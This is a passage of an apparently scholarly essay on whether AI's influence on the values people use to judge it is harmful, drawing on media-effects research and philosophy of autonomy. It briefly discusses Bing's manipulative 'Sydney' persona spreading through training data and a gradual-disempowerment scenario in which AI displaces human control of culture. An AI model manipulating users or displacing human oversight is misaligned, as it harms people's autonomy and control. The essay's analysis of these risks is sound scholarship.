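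The best-known argument that print changed European thought is historian Elizabeth Eisenstein's *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). Eisenstein argued that print spread texts widely, preserved them and made them uniform. A scholar could compare several books at one desk, find contradictions between them, and write to a printer who would correct the next edition. Over time, readers came to expect a text to be the same everywhere.

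Critics found this too deterministic. In *The Nature of the Book* (1998), Adrian Johns replied that early printed books were not very reliable. Pirates reprinted them badly, and printers made mistakes, such as omitting "not" from the commandment against adultery in a London Bible of 1631. Johns argued that readers came to trust print because printers, booksellers and learned societies worked for generations to make it trustworthy.

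Eisenstein and Johns agree that people's expectations of books changed after printing. The argument from precedent fits Eisenstein's account better, because she holds that print led its users to value what it was good at. Johns holds that people already wanted reliable texts and made the book trade supply them, so much of the influence ran from values to print.

### Soap operas and family size in Brazil

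Television offers better evidence, because channels reached similar places in different years. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2008) studied the Brazilian network Rede Globo, whose evening soap operas attract 60 to 80 million viewers. Brazilian women had 5.8 children on average in 1970 and 2.9 in 1991, although the government had no policy of reducing births. In 115 Globo soap operas from 1965 to 1999, 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children, and 21% had one.

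The researchers compared births in the same area before and after Globo's signal arrived, using areas without the signal to allow for the national trend. According to the published article, as quoted in the Conversable Economist blog post *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012), the signal lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by half a percentage point, or 5% of the average. That is about the same effect as 1.6 more years of schooling. The signal accounted for about 7% of the overall fall in fertility. The effect was largest among poorer women and those over 25, who seem to have stopped having children sooner rather than started later.

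La Ferrara and colleagues found no fall in births in an area before Globo's signal arrived, and governments gave out television licences largely as political favours. Both findings make it less likely that Globo expanded first into places where births were already falling. There are also signs that the soap operas themselves mattered. Parents within reach of Globo were more likely to name their children after that year's characters, and a rival network that showed imported programmes had no significant effect on births.

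This is good evidence that television changed what people did, but weaker evidence that it changed their values, because the census did not measure attitudes. A woman might stop at three children because she has come to think a small family is better, or because she has seen on television that a couple can have a small family without the neighbours gossiping. Some of the television writers, who opposed the military government, did hope to change values and used their plots to promote freedom and women's independence.

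### Cable television and attitudes to women in India

Jensen and Oster (2009), in *The Power of TV*, had data on attitudes. They used a survey that visited 2,700 households in 180 Indian villages each year from 2001 to 2003. Cable television first reached 21 of the villages during the second or third year. Their model was

$$y_{ivt} = \beta c_{vt} + \gamma_{iv} + \delta_t + \tau X_{ivt} + \varepsilon_{ivt}$$

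where y is the answer that woman i in village v gives in year t, and c is 1 if her village has cable and 0 if it doesn't. The term γ allows for lasting differences between women, δ for changes that affect everyone in a given year, X for things such as income and age, and ε for chance. That leaves β as the effect of cable. Suppose women's score for tolerating domestic violence falls by 0.3 in the villages that get cable and by 0.1 in the others. Leaving X aside, β is then about −0.2.

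Jensen and Oster found that within the year cable television reached a village, women there became less tolerant of husbands beating their wives, less likely to prefer sons and more independent in household decisions. Fertility also fell.

Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reproduced most of the results from the original data and code, but found them much less secure than they looked. Cable had no effect on women with no schooling, who made up 53.8% of the sample. The measure of tolerance combined answers to six questions, and cable had no effect on three of them.

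Jensen and Oster misdescribed the survey question whose answers changed most with cable. They said it asked whether a husband may beat his wife if her parents do not give the expected jewellery or money. About 80% of the women in Tamil Nadu appeared to say yes, compared with 3.1% in a national health survey. But a dowry murder was in the news at the time, so the interviewers had asked instead about a wife who misused household money. Without that question, the effect of cable on tolerance of beating was smaller and only marginally significant. The effect disappeared when Iversen and Palmer-Jones counted only whether a woman rejected beating in every situation.

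They also calculated that the survey had little chance of detecting effects of this size, which makes the significant results more likely to be flukes. Cable may well have changed some educated women's attitudes, but this survey is weak evidence that it changed village values within a year.

### What radio changed in Rwanda

People may answer a survey differently because their values have changed, or because their beliefs about what others think have changed. Paluck (2009), in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, tried to tell the two apart. Radio had helped to incite the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Ten years later, an organisation called LaBenevolencija produced a radio soap opera to encourage reconciliation, about two fictional communities whose conflict resembled that of the Hutus and Tutsis. In it, a young couple from opposite sides fall in love and start a movement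 for peace.

Paluck grouped 12 communities into similar pairs, then randomly assigned one community in each pair to hear the reconciliation programme and the other to hear a soap opera about health. Every month for a year, researchers brought a stereo and played four 20-minute episodes to about 40 adults in each community, 480 in total. They then interviewed everyone individually and held group discussions.

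The programme taught that violence builds up gradually, that bystanders share responsibility for it and that people can recover from trauma. Its listeners were no more likely to believe these things than people who had listened to a health programme, and were slightly less likely to believe in recovery. But their norms did differ. For someone who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of telling their children to marry within their own group, a year of the programme reduced that chance to about 40%. Listeners were also more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree, and more willing to admit in group discussions that their community was full of mistrust.

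The split between norms and beliefs is not entirely clean. Paluck counts "I advise my children" to marry within the group as a norm, but a parent who says this is presumably giving a personal view. The experiment also covered only twelve communities. Still, it is the best evidence here that a medium can change what people say and do in public while many of their convictions stay the same.

People might stop criticising a medium because they think everyone else has accepted it, which complicates the argument from precedent. If users of the message-reading assistant stopped criticising it for that reason, a survey five years later would record more approval even if nobody cared less about privacy.

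### Entertainment television in Italy

Silvio Berlusconi's private television network, later called Mediaset, spread across Italy in stages during the 1980s. It showed soap operas, cartoons, quiz shows and sport, but no news until 1991. Berlusconi entered politics only in 1993. In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2017) asked whether towns that received the channels before 1985 voted differently from those that received them later.

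The researchers had the position and power of all 1,710 transmitters that Mediaset was using in 1985. For each town, they calculated the signal strength and what it would have been if Italy were flat. Two neighbouring towns might be equally far from a transmitter but have different reception because a hill blocked the signal to one of them. The difference in reception between such towns is unlikely to reflect anything about the people who lived there.

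Berlusconi's party got about one percentage point more of the vote in the towns with early reception, a difference that lasted for five elections, until 2008. Among people who had first received the channels before the age of 10 or after 55, the difference was close to ten points. Nearly the whole country could watch by 1990, so a few extra years of quiz shows and soap operas still affected voting more than two decades later.

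Durante and colleagues give separate explanations for the young and the old. People who had Mediaset as children did worse on reading and number tests as adults, took less interest in politics and joined fewer voluntary groups. Berlusconi's simple language may have appealed to them. Older viewers had grown attached to the network, so they watched its news when it was introduced in 1991, and that news strongly favoured Berlusconi.

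People may vote for the same party for very different reasons, so votes do not directly measure values. Angelucci and De Sio (2023), in *The Cultural (Even More Than Political) Legacy of Entertainment TV*, think values provide a better explanation than lower ability. In a 2006 survey of Italian voters, they found that early access to Mediaset had larger and more reliable effects on value orientations than on political attitudes. This is probably the most direct support for the weaker claim in the television research. But the survey took place about twenty years after the difference in reception, so it cannot show when or how the values changed.

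### Mobile internet and trust in government

In the largest study, *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2020) combined maps of 3G mobile internet coverage with surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. They compared how opinions changed in 2,232 regions as coverage spread. On average, better access to mobile internet made people less likely to approve of their government.

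The effect appeared only where governments did not censor the internet, and it was stronger where they censored newspapers and broadcasting. In the published version, Guriev and colleagues add that it reversed in the few countries with the least corruption. After corruption scandals such as the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore companies, people in regions with 3G were more likely to see their government as corrupt. As 3G coverage spread in Europe, governing parties lost votes and populist opposition parties gained them, while other opposition parties neither gained nor lost.

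This suggests that people were finding out what their governments had done. The survey questions that Guriev and colleagues used fit this reading, because they were yes-or-no questions about whether people had confidence in the government, the courts and the honesty of elections, and whether corruption was widespread. Someone who hated corruption in 2008 and discovered in 2016 how much of it there was could change every answer while keeping the same values.

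The study is therefore strong evidence that a medium can change how people judge those in power, but it gives little support to either historical claim. Votes for populists may also reflect changed values, but they could equally come from disappointed people who have given up on the parties they know.

### Judging a medium by values it helped to form

The older Italian viewers are close to an example of the stronger claim. Watching Mediaset made them fonder of it, and they later chose its news over that of the public channels. In June 1995 Italians voted in a referendum affecting the network, which could have stopped one owner from holding three national channels, and about 57% chose to leave the rules as they were. Comparing the votes of towns with early and late reception would be a good test of the stronger claim. The national result alone can't show whether viewers had come to value something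 new or just didn't want to lose their favourite programmes.

A 2015 experiment by the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang comes closer to a test. They gave students in Beijing free software for getting around internet censorship. Access alone had little effect, since many students did not use it to read foreign news. But the researchers also rewarded some students for reading foreign news over a few months, and those students kept reading it after the rewards stopped and were more willing to pay to keep their access. Using an uncensored internet had made them want one, perhaps because they had come to value free information more, or perhaps only because they had learned how much they had been missing. The experiment does not fully separate these explanations.

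Attitudes to press freedom may have changed in a similar way over centuries. The English government used to require printers to get a licence before publishing. John Milton attacked this system in *Areopagitica* (1644), though he would not have extended toleration to Catholics. When Parliament let licensing lapse in 1695, the House of Commons gave mostly practical reasons, such as the trouble the law caused the book trade, and said nothing about a general right to publish. Many people came to value a free press for its own sake only in the following century. Sweden passed a law protecting it in 1766, and the United States added protection for it to the Constitution in 1791.

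Print could easily have helped to make people value press freedom. Printers stood to gain from it and could publish arguments for it, and readers used to uncensored newspapers would have missed them if censorship had returned. People now judge newspapers partly by whether they are free of government control, which looks circular if print helped to create that standard. But print, though necessary for anyone to value a free press, was not sufficient, since presses operated under censorship for centuries in much of Europe without making press freedom popular. Religious conflict and the growth of parliaments also played a part, and historians cannot isolate print's effect because they have no otherwise similar England without presses for comparison.

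The camera helped to form a value, privacy, that people then used against it. Kodak began selling a simple camera to amateurs in 1888. Two years later, the Boston lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis complained in *The Right to Privacy* that instant photographs and gossiping newspapers were invading private life, and they wanted the law to recognise a right to be let alone. In 1902 New York's highest court ruled against Abigail Roberson, a young woman whose portrait a flour company had printed on thousands of posters without her consent. The public was indignant, and the state passed a privacy law the next year.

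People cared about privacy long before cameras, and Warren and Brandeis built their argument on older law about letters and unpublished writing. So the camera probably led people to apply an existing value to a new situation. The case is still useful because it shows that a medium can shape its users' values in a way that turns them against it, although people sometimes assume that such influence will make users approve of the medium. The same happens with the people who switch off the message-reading assistant because they have come to miss their privacy.

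The high standing of literacy may be the best example of the stronger claim, and also the hardest to test. Almost everyone who writes about the effects of writing spent years at school learning to value it, and few educated people would now judge it as Thamus did. Scribner and Cole's work suggests that schooling is more responsible for this than the script, since the Vai could read and write without treating literacy as the mark of an educated mind. People also judge newer media by the standards of the written word. Durante and colleagues, for example, used a reading test as part of their evidence on how entertainment television had affected Italian children.

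## The argument that AI is one more medium 

People who think the loop between human and AI values is harmless in itself usually start from the history of older media. Their argument from precedent has five steps:

1. Earlier media changed the values by which people later judged them.
2. Those judgments are not void for that reason.
3. So circularity alone is no defect.
4. AI is like those media in the ways that matter here.
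5. So AI's circularity is no defect.

The first three steps need little history. A sceptic can show that circularity alone is no defect with one sound judgment that rests on a circular standard, such as a violinist's judgment of a former teacher. So it matters little for these steps if cable television changed fewer minds in India than economists first thought. The historical cases matter more for the fourth step, because a violin lesson is very unlike a product that companies sell worldwide, and a television network is a little more like one.

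Someone can accept that circularity alone is not a defect and still think that AI's circularity is one. Wet hands are harmless in themselves but dangerous for someone changing a fuse. Likewise, a medium that shapes people's standards may be harmless while they can still compare it with something else, and harmful once they can't. A critic who thinks this accepts the first three steps and rejects the fourth, so a sceptic who has defended only the first three hasn't yet shown anything about AI.

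### Whether people are right to approve of print

The second step is also open to doubt. People may approve of print only because print formed them. A schoolteacher who has spent forty years among books will almost certainly say that books have been good for humanity, and might have said so even if books had harmed it. If so, their approval is poor evidence, for the same reason that the five-year rating of the message-reading assistant is.

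Sceptics can reply that this doubt applies too widely. Novels and newspapers, among other things, shaped the standards of AI's critics, so if shaping makes a judgment void, their disapproval of AI is void too. Anyone who rejected every standard shaped by outside influences would have none left for criticising anything.

The critic can fall back on a more moderate position and give less weight to judgments a medium has shaped, without discarding them. A court lets a mother testify about her son, but may give her word less weight than a stranger's. It then helps to have reasons for valuing a medium that don't rest on values it created, and there are several for writing and print. Long before parents could read a pamphlet about clean water, they wanted their children to live. The Vai found their script useful without a school to teach them that literate people are better people.

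This defence of print creates a problem for the sceptic. If older values justify people's approval, that approval does not rest on a circular standard, and print looks less like a precedent for AI. The sceptic can fairly reply that the shaped judgment and the independent one agree, so the shaping evidently did no damage. But this reply requires an independent judgment for comparison. The second step is therefore safest where a medium has not shaped all the relevant values, and we do not yet know whether that will be true of AI.

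Another worry is that some of the precedents were wrongs. Radio helped to incite genocide in Rwanda, and governments have used broadcasting to make their subjects loyal and then cited that loyalty to justify their rule. The sceptic can blame the killing in the first case and the lies and censorship in the second, and can add that one innocent case is enough for the argument, even if others are bad. This reply works for the genocide but less well for the governments, because using manufactured loyalty to justify their rule seems wrong even apart from the lies. But that objection is to how governments use people's approval, and a broadcaster could shape its audience's standards without citing their approval to justify anything.

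Critics also point out that nobody planned most of the earlier changes. Gutenberg, for example, did not set out to start the Reformation. People may have accepted print because there was nobody to blame and nothing they could do. AI companies, however, write down the values they want their systems to have and train the systems to match.

The contrast is real, but less sharp than it looks. Some of Globo's scriptwriters hoped to change Brazilian attitudes, and legislators decided what printers could publish. An AI company that releases an assistant also can't choose to have no influence. The chatbots that Rahman and colleagues tested had instructions not to advocate any value, and their users' priorities shifted anyway. A company can choose between designs or decline to release an assistant, and it should answer for that choice in a way that Gutenberg need not. If it chooses carelessly or selfishly,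 people can object to that. But the company's foresight only makes it more responsible for the loop, and doesn't make the loop itself bad.

### Whether present values need protecting

Someone who thinks AI should leave people's values alone is recommending the values people have now, and that recommendation also needs a defence. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) devised a way to challenge people to give this kind of defence. They were discussing medical treatments that would raise human intelligence, which many people thought would have bad consequences even if the treatments were safe.

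They suspected status quo bias, an unjustified preference for an option because it is the existing one. In a survey they cite, Californian electricity customers chose between six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with a reliable supply, 60.2% preferred the combination they already had, and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that other group, 58.3% preferred their own unreliable service, and 5.8% preferred the reliable one.

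Under the reversal test, anyone who thinks that changing something in one direction would be bad overall should also consider changing it in the opposite direction. If they think that would be bad too, they have to explain why the present position can't be improved, and if they can't, Bostrom and Ord suspect bias. Human intelligence, for example, could have settled at many levels, but there are very few at which a small change in either direction would make things worse. It would be a remarkable coincidence if humanity were at one of them.

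A critic might say that it would be bad if AI assistants led people to care less about privacy, and also bad if they led people to care more. That critic has to explain why people today care about privacy exactly the right amount, when their grandparents cared a different amount and people in other countries still do.

Bostrom and Ord consider several ways to meet this burden, and some of them carry over to values:

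- The present level may be the product of long adaptation, as the size of the human heart is. Customs about privacy may likewise have adjusted over generations to what people need. Bostrom and Ord warn that this reasoning fails when circumstances have changed, and customs that suited paper letters may not suit an assistant that reads them.
- The change may cost more than it is worth, as a switch to metric units might in the United States. If people stopped minding who read their messages, they would have to rewrite laws and renegotiate friendships. Those costs come once, however, and the benefits could last.
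- The possible losses may be much larger than the possible gains. This is a good reason for caution when it is true, but somebody has to show that it is true in the particular case, since uncertainty covers unexpected benefits too.

They also worry that a very large improvement might turn someone into a different person, which could be bad for the original person. They reply that children change profoundly as they grow up, and nobody thinks that is bad for them.

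A second version of the test deals with the drawbacks of change itself. Bostrom and Ord imagine that poison in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and that doctors offset this with a permanent treatment that raises it by the same amount. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave people cleverer than ever. It would be absurd to add more poison to keep intelligence where it was. They conclude that the higher level must be better, and that the treatment would have been good even without the poison.

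This works because nearly everyone agrees that more intelligence is better than less, at least when they picture the poison. Values are harder, because people judge a change in a value partly by using that value. Suppose a person gives privacy a weight of v and scores a society in which people give it a weight of x as

$$S(x) = -(x - v)^2$$

The score is highest when x equals v. A person with a weight of 0.7 thinks 0.7 is ideal, and if five years with an assistant lower the weight to 0.4, the same person will think 0.4 is ideal. Bostrom and Ord picture society moving along a fixed curve, so it would take luck to be at the peak. Here the peak moves with the person's weight, so being at the peak is expected and is not evidence that the person is right.

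Real people are not quite like this, since someone can wish they were more generous or less jealous. But a person who feels that way about a value would welcome a change in it rather than want it frozen.

Bostrom and Ord apply the reversal test only to judgments about consequences. They set aside moral constraints and the view that a situation can be worse because of how it came about. An objection to the loop in itself is therefore outside the test's scope, because it is supposed to hold whatever the results. The test applies to critics who think any movement away from present values is a loss, but not to those who object to how the movement happens.

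The reversal test is also less conclusive about very large changes, as Bostrom and Ord concede, because a wide range of possibilities is more likely to contain the best one. Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought, and that they missed a way to meet its burden. Even so, a critic who wants to keep people's values as they are should be able to give some reason beyond being used to them.

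### AI among writing, markets and bureaucracies

The fourth step of the argument from precedent is that AI is relevantly like earlier media. Its most natural support is *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), which classes large models with writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies.

In this argument, cultural technologies are things like writing, pictures and internet search, which let people use information that other people have produced. Social technologies condense information so that large numbers of people can coordinate. Markets do this with prices. When a bad harvest raises the price of coffee, buyers can respond without ever hearing about the harvest. The price is useful partly because it leaves out nearly everything about the harvest.

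According to Farrell and colleagues, large models summarise an enormous body of human writing and let people rearrange it, for example by turning a plain argument into a flowery one. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. On this view the machine is a go-between, and people mistake it for a person much as they talk about what "the market" wants.

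Cosma Shalizi, a statistician and one of the four co-authors, argues more bluntly in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs* (2025) that language models are a cultural technology. All technologies pass from person to person, but Shalizi calls a technology specifically cultural if it changes how that transmission works, as sound recording did. In Shalizi's view, language models have no beliefs, desires or goals, and telling one to behave like an agent only makes it produce the kind of text that would follow a description of an agent. Shalizi considers worrying that such models will become uncontrollable intelligences about as sensible as having nightmares about a library's card catalogue.

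None of the four argues that circularity is harmless. Farrell and colleagues separate the question of what large models are from the question of what they will do to society, and they think the effects could be profound, for good and ill. They note that markets and bureaucracies also shape what individuals know and decide, sometimes for the worse. In their view, societies adapted to earlier technologies through long, deliberate effort, establishing editors, libel laws and financial regulators that limited the damage.

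So the sceptic can borrow the classification but needs a further argument, because two things in the same class can differ in the respect that matters. The class is also very broad, since it includes both card catalogues and state bureaucracies. It would be much more reassuring to learn that AI's influence on people's standards is about as large as a card catalogue's than that it is about as large as a state bureaucracy's.

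Farrell and Shalizi return to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). They still call it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making, but they are more interested in how simplified pictures of society change the society they describe, and in who benefits from those changes.

One of Farrell and Shalizi's examples is the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The owners of the grain elevators, who bought from the farmers, could then mix good grain with poor until the mixture only just earned the higher grade. Farmers felt robbed, but the grades looked like a technical matter and they struggled to explain what was wrong. Farrell and Shalizi think people may have similar trouble describing what AI does to them,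 even when they know they don't like it.

The grades became the standard by which everyone judged grain, and the people who profited from that standard were well placed to defend it. The farmers still noticed that they were losing money and protested, presumably because they could check their earnings without relying on the grades. A shift in values might be harder to notice, since it needn't make anybody poorer.

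Farrell and Shalizi also give a more direct example of the loop. Social media companies guess what each user would like to see next, and these guesses may gradually change how users understand themselves. Farrell and Shalizi consider the feedback between such models and society important and poorly understood. They say that AI differs from past social technologies, and they want researchers to find out how. This does not establish the fourth step, which requires that none of the differences matter to circularity.

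### Medium or agent

The historian Yuval Noah Harari, in *Artificial Intelligence*, draws the opposite lesson from print. Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but could not write a new commentary on it, whereas AI can. In an interview, *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he adds that people with a printing press decide what to print, but AI is starting to make such decisions itself. He concludes that AI is an agent and every earlier technology was a tool. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, calls this an increasingly common mistake and maintains that AI is a tool.

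Farrell and colleagues argue more specifically that large models lack people's ability to perceive and act on a changing world, build models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and design new goals. They saw no reason in principle why an artificial system could not do these things, but in March 2025 they judged all existing systems to be very far from it.

Much of that judgment is now out of date. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) describes language models as the core of agents that perceive their surroundings, make decisions and act with minimal human supervision. An agent repairing a computer program can run it, read the error message, revise its guess about the cause and try again. It acts on something that changes and uses the evidence to correct itself. It is less clear that agents form new goals, because people usually set the main task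 and the agent works out only the smaller steps.

Farrell and Shalizi could correctly reply that the model inside the agent is still a statistical model of text, but that doesn't settle what the whole system can do. A program that predicts words can send an email once somebody connects it to an email account. The comparison with a card catalogue fits a model that waits for questions much better than it fits an agent that works through somebody's inbox overnight.

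However, whether AI is an agent may matter less for circularity than either side thinks. Bureaucracies have no intentions, as Farrell and Shalizi point out, but they have still reshaped whole societies. AI could likewise be very influential even if it is only a medium.

If AI is instead an agent, the sceptic can compare it to teachers rather than to earlier media. Teachers compose lessons, answer questions and act on their own initiative. They also shape the standards by which their pupils later judge them, and nobody thinks this makes those judgments void. Harari is right that a printing press couldn't write a commentary on the Bible, but human agents such as village priests have always been able to.

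People expect far more of teachers than of a printing press, so comparing AI to a teacher invites closer scrutiny of it. People want to know who trained a teacher and who employs them, and they would dismiss one who used lessons to recruit for a sect. If AI systems are more like teachers, how they shape people's standards matters more, but the fact that they shape those standards is still not a defect.

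### Culture that need not pass through people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) raise a more serious challenge to the fourth step. They fear that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, the state and culture without any AI system seizing power. Their argument about culture doesn't require AI to have goals of its own.

Kulveit and colleagues think of ideas, practices and values as variants that compete to spread. Until now every variant has needed people to carry it, and they think this dependence has protected people. Useful variants, such as recipes or ways of settling disputes, often spread because the communities that adopted them did well. Very harmful ones tended to disappear along with the communities that adopted them. For example, the Shakers, a celibate Christian sect, could survive only by finding converts, and very few are left.

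With earlier technologies, the spread of ideas still depended on people. Print helped pamphlets spread faster, but somebody still had to write a pamphlet, print it, and like it enough to pass it on, and any of those people could refuse. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI is the first technology that could eventually replace human thought in all these roles. An idea might then spread because AI systems can easily understand and transmit it, or because it benefits them, regardless of its effect on people.

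In a footnote, they grant that culture shapes what people want, and that the modern Western idea of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier societies. But they think we can still ask whether a culture is good for people. So their objection is that AI could remove something that used to keep this circular process from going badly wrong, not that the process is circular.

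Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and those texts became training data for later models. Models from other companies then fell into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues say the actual harm was small. The example also only partly supports their argument, because Sydney spread through people at nearly every stage, as a good ghost story does. Users found it fascinating and journalists found it newsworthy.

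Moltbook, a discussion site like Reddit where only AI agents are supposed to post, offers a larger test. De Marzo and colleagues collected about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 active agents, from the site's launch in January 2026 to early October. The agents' activity resembled people's in many ways. For instance, a few posts got most of the attention, and a ten-hour-old post attracted new comments at about a tenth the rate of a one-hour-old post.

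A Reddit discussion with ten times as many comments as another typically gets about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it gets only about six times as many. As the agents' discussions grew, most comments still answered the original post, and few answered each other. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites other researchers who found that agents seldom replied to those who had replied to them and often posted near-duplicates. One group of these researchers called the result an illusion of sociality.

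People were also more involved in the site than its description suggests. A security company found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each, and that the site had no way to check whether an agent was acting on its own. Human creators wrote the agents' instructions. The number of weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 around the launch and later fell by more than 90%, although agents were still writing about 10,000 posts a day in October.

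AI systems can already exchange millions of messages without a person approving each one, which no earlier medium made possible. It is much less clear that they are passing on a culture. De Marzo and colleagues measured how much agents posted and when, which is not enough to tell whether any value spread from one agent to another, let alone from the agents to people.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual disempowerment scenarios for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption. AI has advanced quickly since Kulveit and colleagues wrote, so the assumption has held so far. But their conclusion also requires people to let AI take over nearly all the writing, choosing and passing-on. People might keep doing some of this themselves even if AI did it better, much as they still go to amateur concerts.

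The most extreme scenario would also fall outside value co-evolution, because culture would pass mainly between AI systems and people's values would no longer affect it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder, more relevant outcome in which AI writes most of what people read and fills many of the roles of friends, advisers and therapists. People's choices still have some influence in this scenario, but a bad idea passes through fewer people before someone adopts it.

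### What would make AI different in kind

AI differs from print in some ways, but even a large difference in degree does not defeat the argument from precedent. A critic has to show a difference in kind, which means either a new objection or the loss of a safeguard that used to work.

A newspaper that doubles its circulation has more influence of the kind it already had. If a government closes all its competitors, readers lose a safeguard, because they can no longer compare reports. That loss can also come about gradually. In a town with ten newspapers that close one by one, readers can compare reports until the ninth closes. So a critic may start from a difference of degree, provided they can say which safeguard eventually fails and roughly when.

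An objection to AI in particular has to identify a difference from earlier media that makes it worse for people to judge AI's influence by values that AI has helped shape. The difference might make people's approval useless as evidence, or leave nobody in a position to disagree. Novelty alone isn't enough. Machines that write commentaries on the Bible are new, but it takes a further argument to show that their readers have lost anything. Showing that AI does harm isn't enough either. If AI companions made people lonelier, that would be a good reason to change them, but people could say so using an idea of loneliness that the companions had not altered.

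Kulveit and colleagues do identify a relevant difference between AI and earlier media. Culture still depended on people to carry it under every earlier medium, and this dependence is a safeguard, because without it a harmful value could last much longer. However, they describe its loss as a possible future. People still wrote the agents' instructions on Moltbook, and elsewhere people still decide what to read and repeat.

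The critics' four main replies are based on features that AI already has, at least to some extent. For each reply, critics must show something different and explain how AI differs from an older case.

| What is new about AI | What a critic has to show | Older case |
|---|---|---|
| A few systems reach a very large number of people | Too few people or rival systems remain outside the influence to provide a comparison | National broadcasters without competitors |
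| Systems fit their answers to each person in private | Other people can't see the influence well enough to criticise it | Tutors, confessors and private letters |
| Systems change quickly | Values shift before people can notice and correct the change | The spread of television in the 1950s |
| Developers train systems on human values | Training builds the system's past influence into its standard, so that mistakes look like successes | Networks that chose programmes by audience ratings |

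The older cases don't all favour the sceptic. Many people objected to broadcasting monopolies, and some countries broke them up. If AI turned out to resemble a monopoly broadcaster, that precedent would be a reason to worry, even though AI would not be different in kind.

A critic could also combine the replies by arguing that a change in values is harder to correct when it is both rapid and universal than when it is only one of these. If an assistant reached nearly everyone within five years, there might be hardly anyone left who could explain from experience what those who objected in the first year had been trying to protect.

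## When the way values change is objectionable

Someone may stop caring who reads their messages because they have thought hard about it, or because five years with an assistant have worn them down. The resulting attitude could be the same, but most people would object only in the second case. If circularity alone is no defect, acceptable changes of values may differ from unacceptable ones in how they come about.

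A process test is a way of judging a change in values by how it came about, regardless of what the new values are. People who disagree about whether the new values are better might still agree that someone caused the change unfairly. Philosophers have proposed several process tests, based on the person's control over the change, the history of the value, the power of whoever caused the change, and what the person would think if they learned the cause.

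### Keeping control of the change

The AI safety researcher Nora Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel dozes through a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he listens carefully for several weeks and goes to more concerts until he loves the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system recommends a series of jazz videos, and a few weeks later Finley is going to concerts and reading books about jazz.

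Loving jazz is harmless, so if something went wrong in Elsa's case, it was the way her values changed. On Ammann's account, a change of values is legitimate to the extent that the person determined it themselves and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel could have given up at any point. Elsa may have chosen freely to go to the first meeting, but the cult's methods then undermined her ability to turn back.

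Ammann concludes that the change in Finley was neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Nobody coerced Finley, who could have closed the app. But the company chose the videos largely to make money, and recommender systems can encourage compulsive watching, which makes it harder to stop and think. Ammann also counts it against the change that Finley, unlike Daniel, began with no inkling that jazz might be worth loving. That seems too strict, since someone who first hears jazz through a neighbour's wall has no inkling either, and nobody would worry about how they came to like it.

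This test works less well for changes that people can't safely interrupt. One of Ammann's readers compared them to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop. A heavy drinker who expects to want to leave treatment might choose a clinic that locks its doors for a month. Ammann could reply that the drinker determined the change by agreeing to the locked doors. But Elsa agreed to attend the first meeting, so the test would have to specify how much people must know when they give up control. Ammann accepts that the test would rule out some good changes, such as pressing a button that magically made everyone peaceful, but fears much worse outcomes if people abandoned the test.

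Ammann argues that preventing a legitimate change can also be wrong. A society that arbitrarily stopped people from taking up new pursuits would deny them a say in their own lives. Ammann also draws on John Stuart Mill's argument that people should keep some room to change their minds because they have so often been wrong about what is valuable.

AI could take away this room without anyone intending it. Ammann draws on philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse, in which people replace a rich value with a simple measure and then stop noticing whatever the measure leaves out. A student who started out curious may end up caring only about grades. A company that lets an AI system sort job applications by its existing criteria may never see the odd application that would have changed its idea of a good employee. Someone who asks an assistant to suggest a hobby may hear only about hobbies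 that suit the values they already have.

So an assistant that left its users' values unchanged could also do wrong by Ammann's standard. This makes the standard a poor basis for objecting to value co-evolution itself, because people can wrong each other by blocking influence as well as by exerting it.

### The history of a value

A person may also want to know whether a value they already have is really their own, which philosophers discuss as a question of autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as living by one's own reasons and motives, not ones produced by manipulative or distorting outside forces. On Harry Frankfurt's influential view, people act autonomously when they wholeheartedly want to be moved by the desire they act on. But a skilful cult could give Elsa both a love of jazz and a wholehearted wish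 to go on loving it. John Christman and Alfred Mele therefore added conditions on how the person came to have the desire.

Mele, in *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993, online 2020), quotes the conditions that Christman had proposed two years earlier. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

- they did not resist its development when they paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention;
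- their lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection;
- their reflection was at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Elsa's love of jazz fails the test because drugs and pressure inhibited her reflection. Finley's probably passes, even though Finley had little control over the videos, because Finley would have had no reason to resist the change. The answer would change if Finley would have been annoyed to learn that the company was promoting jazz because jazz fans watched more advertisements.

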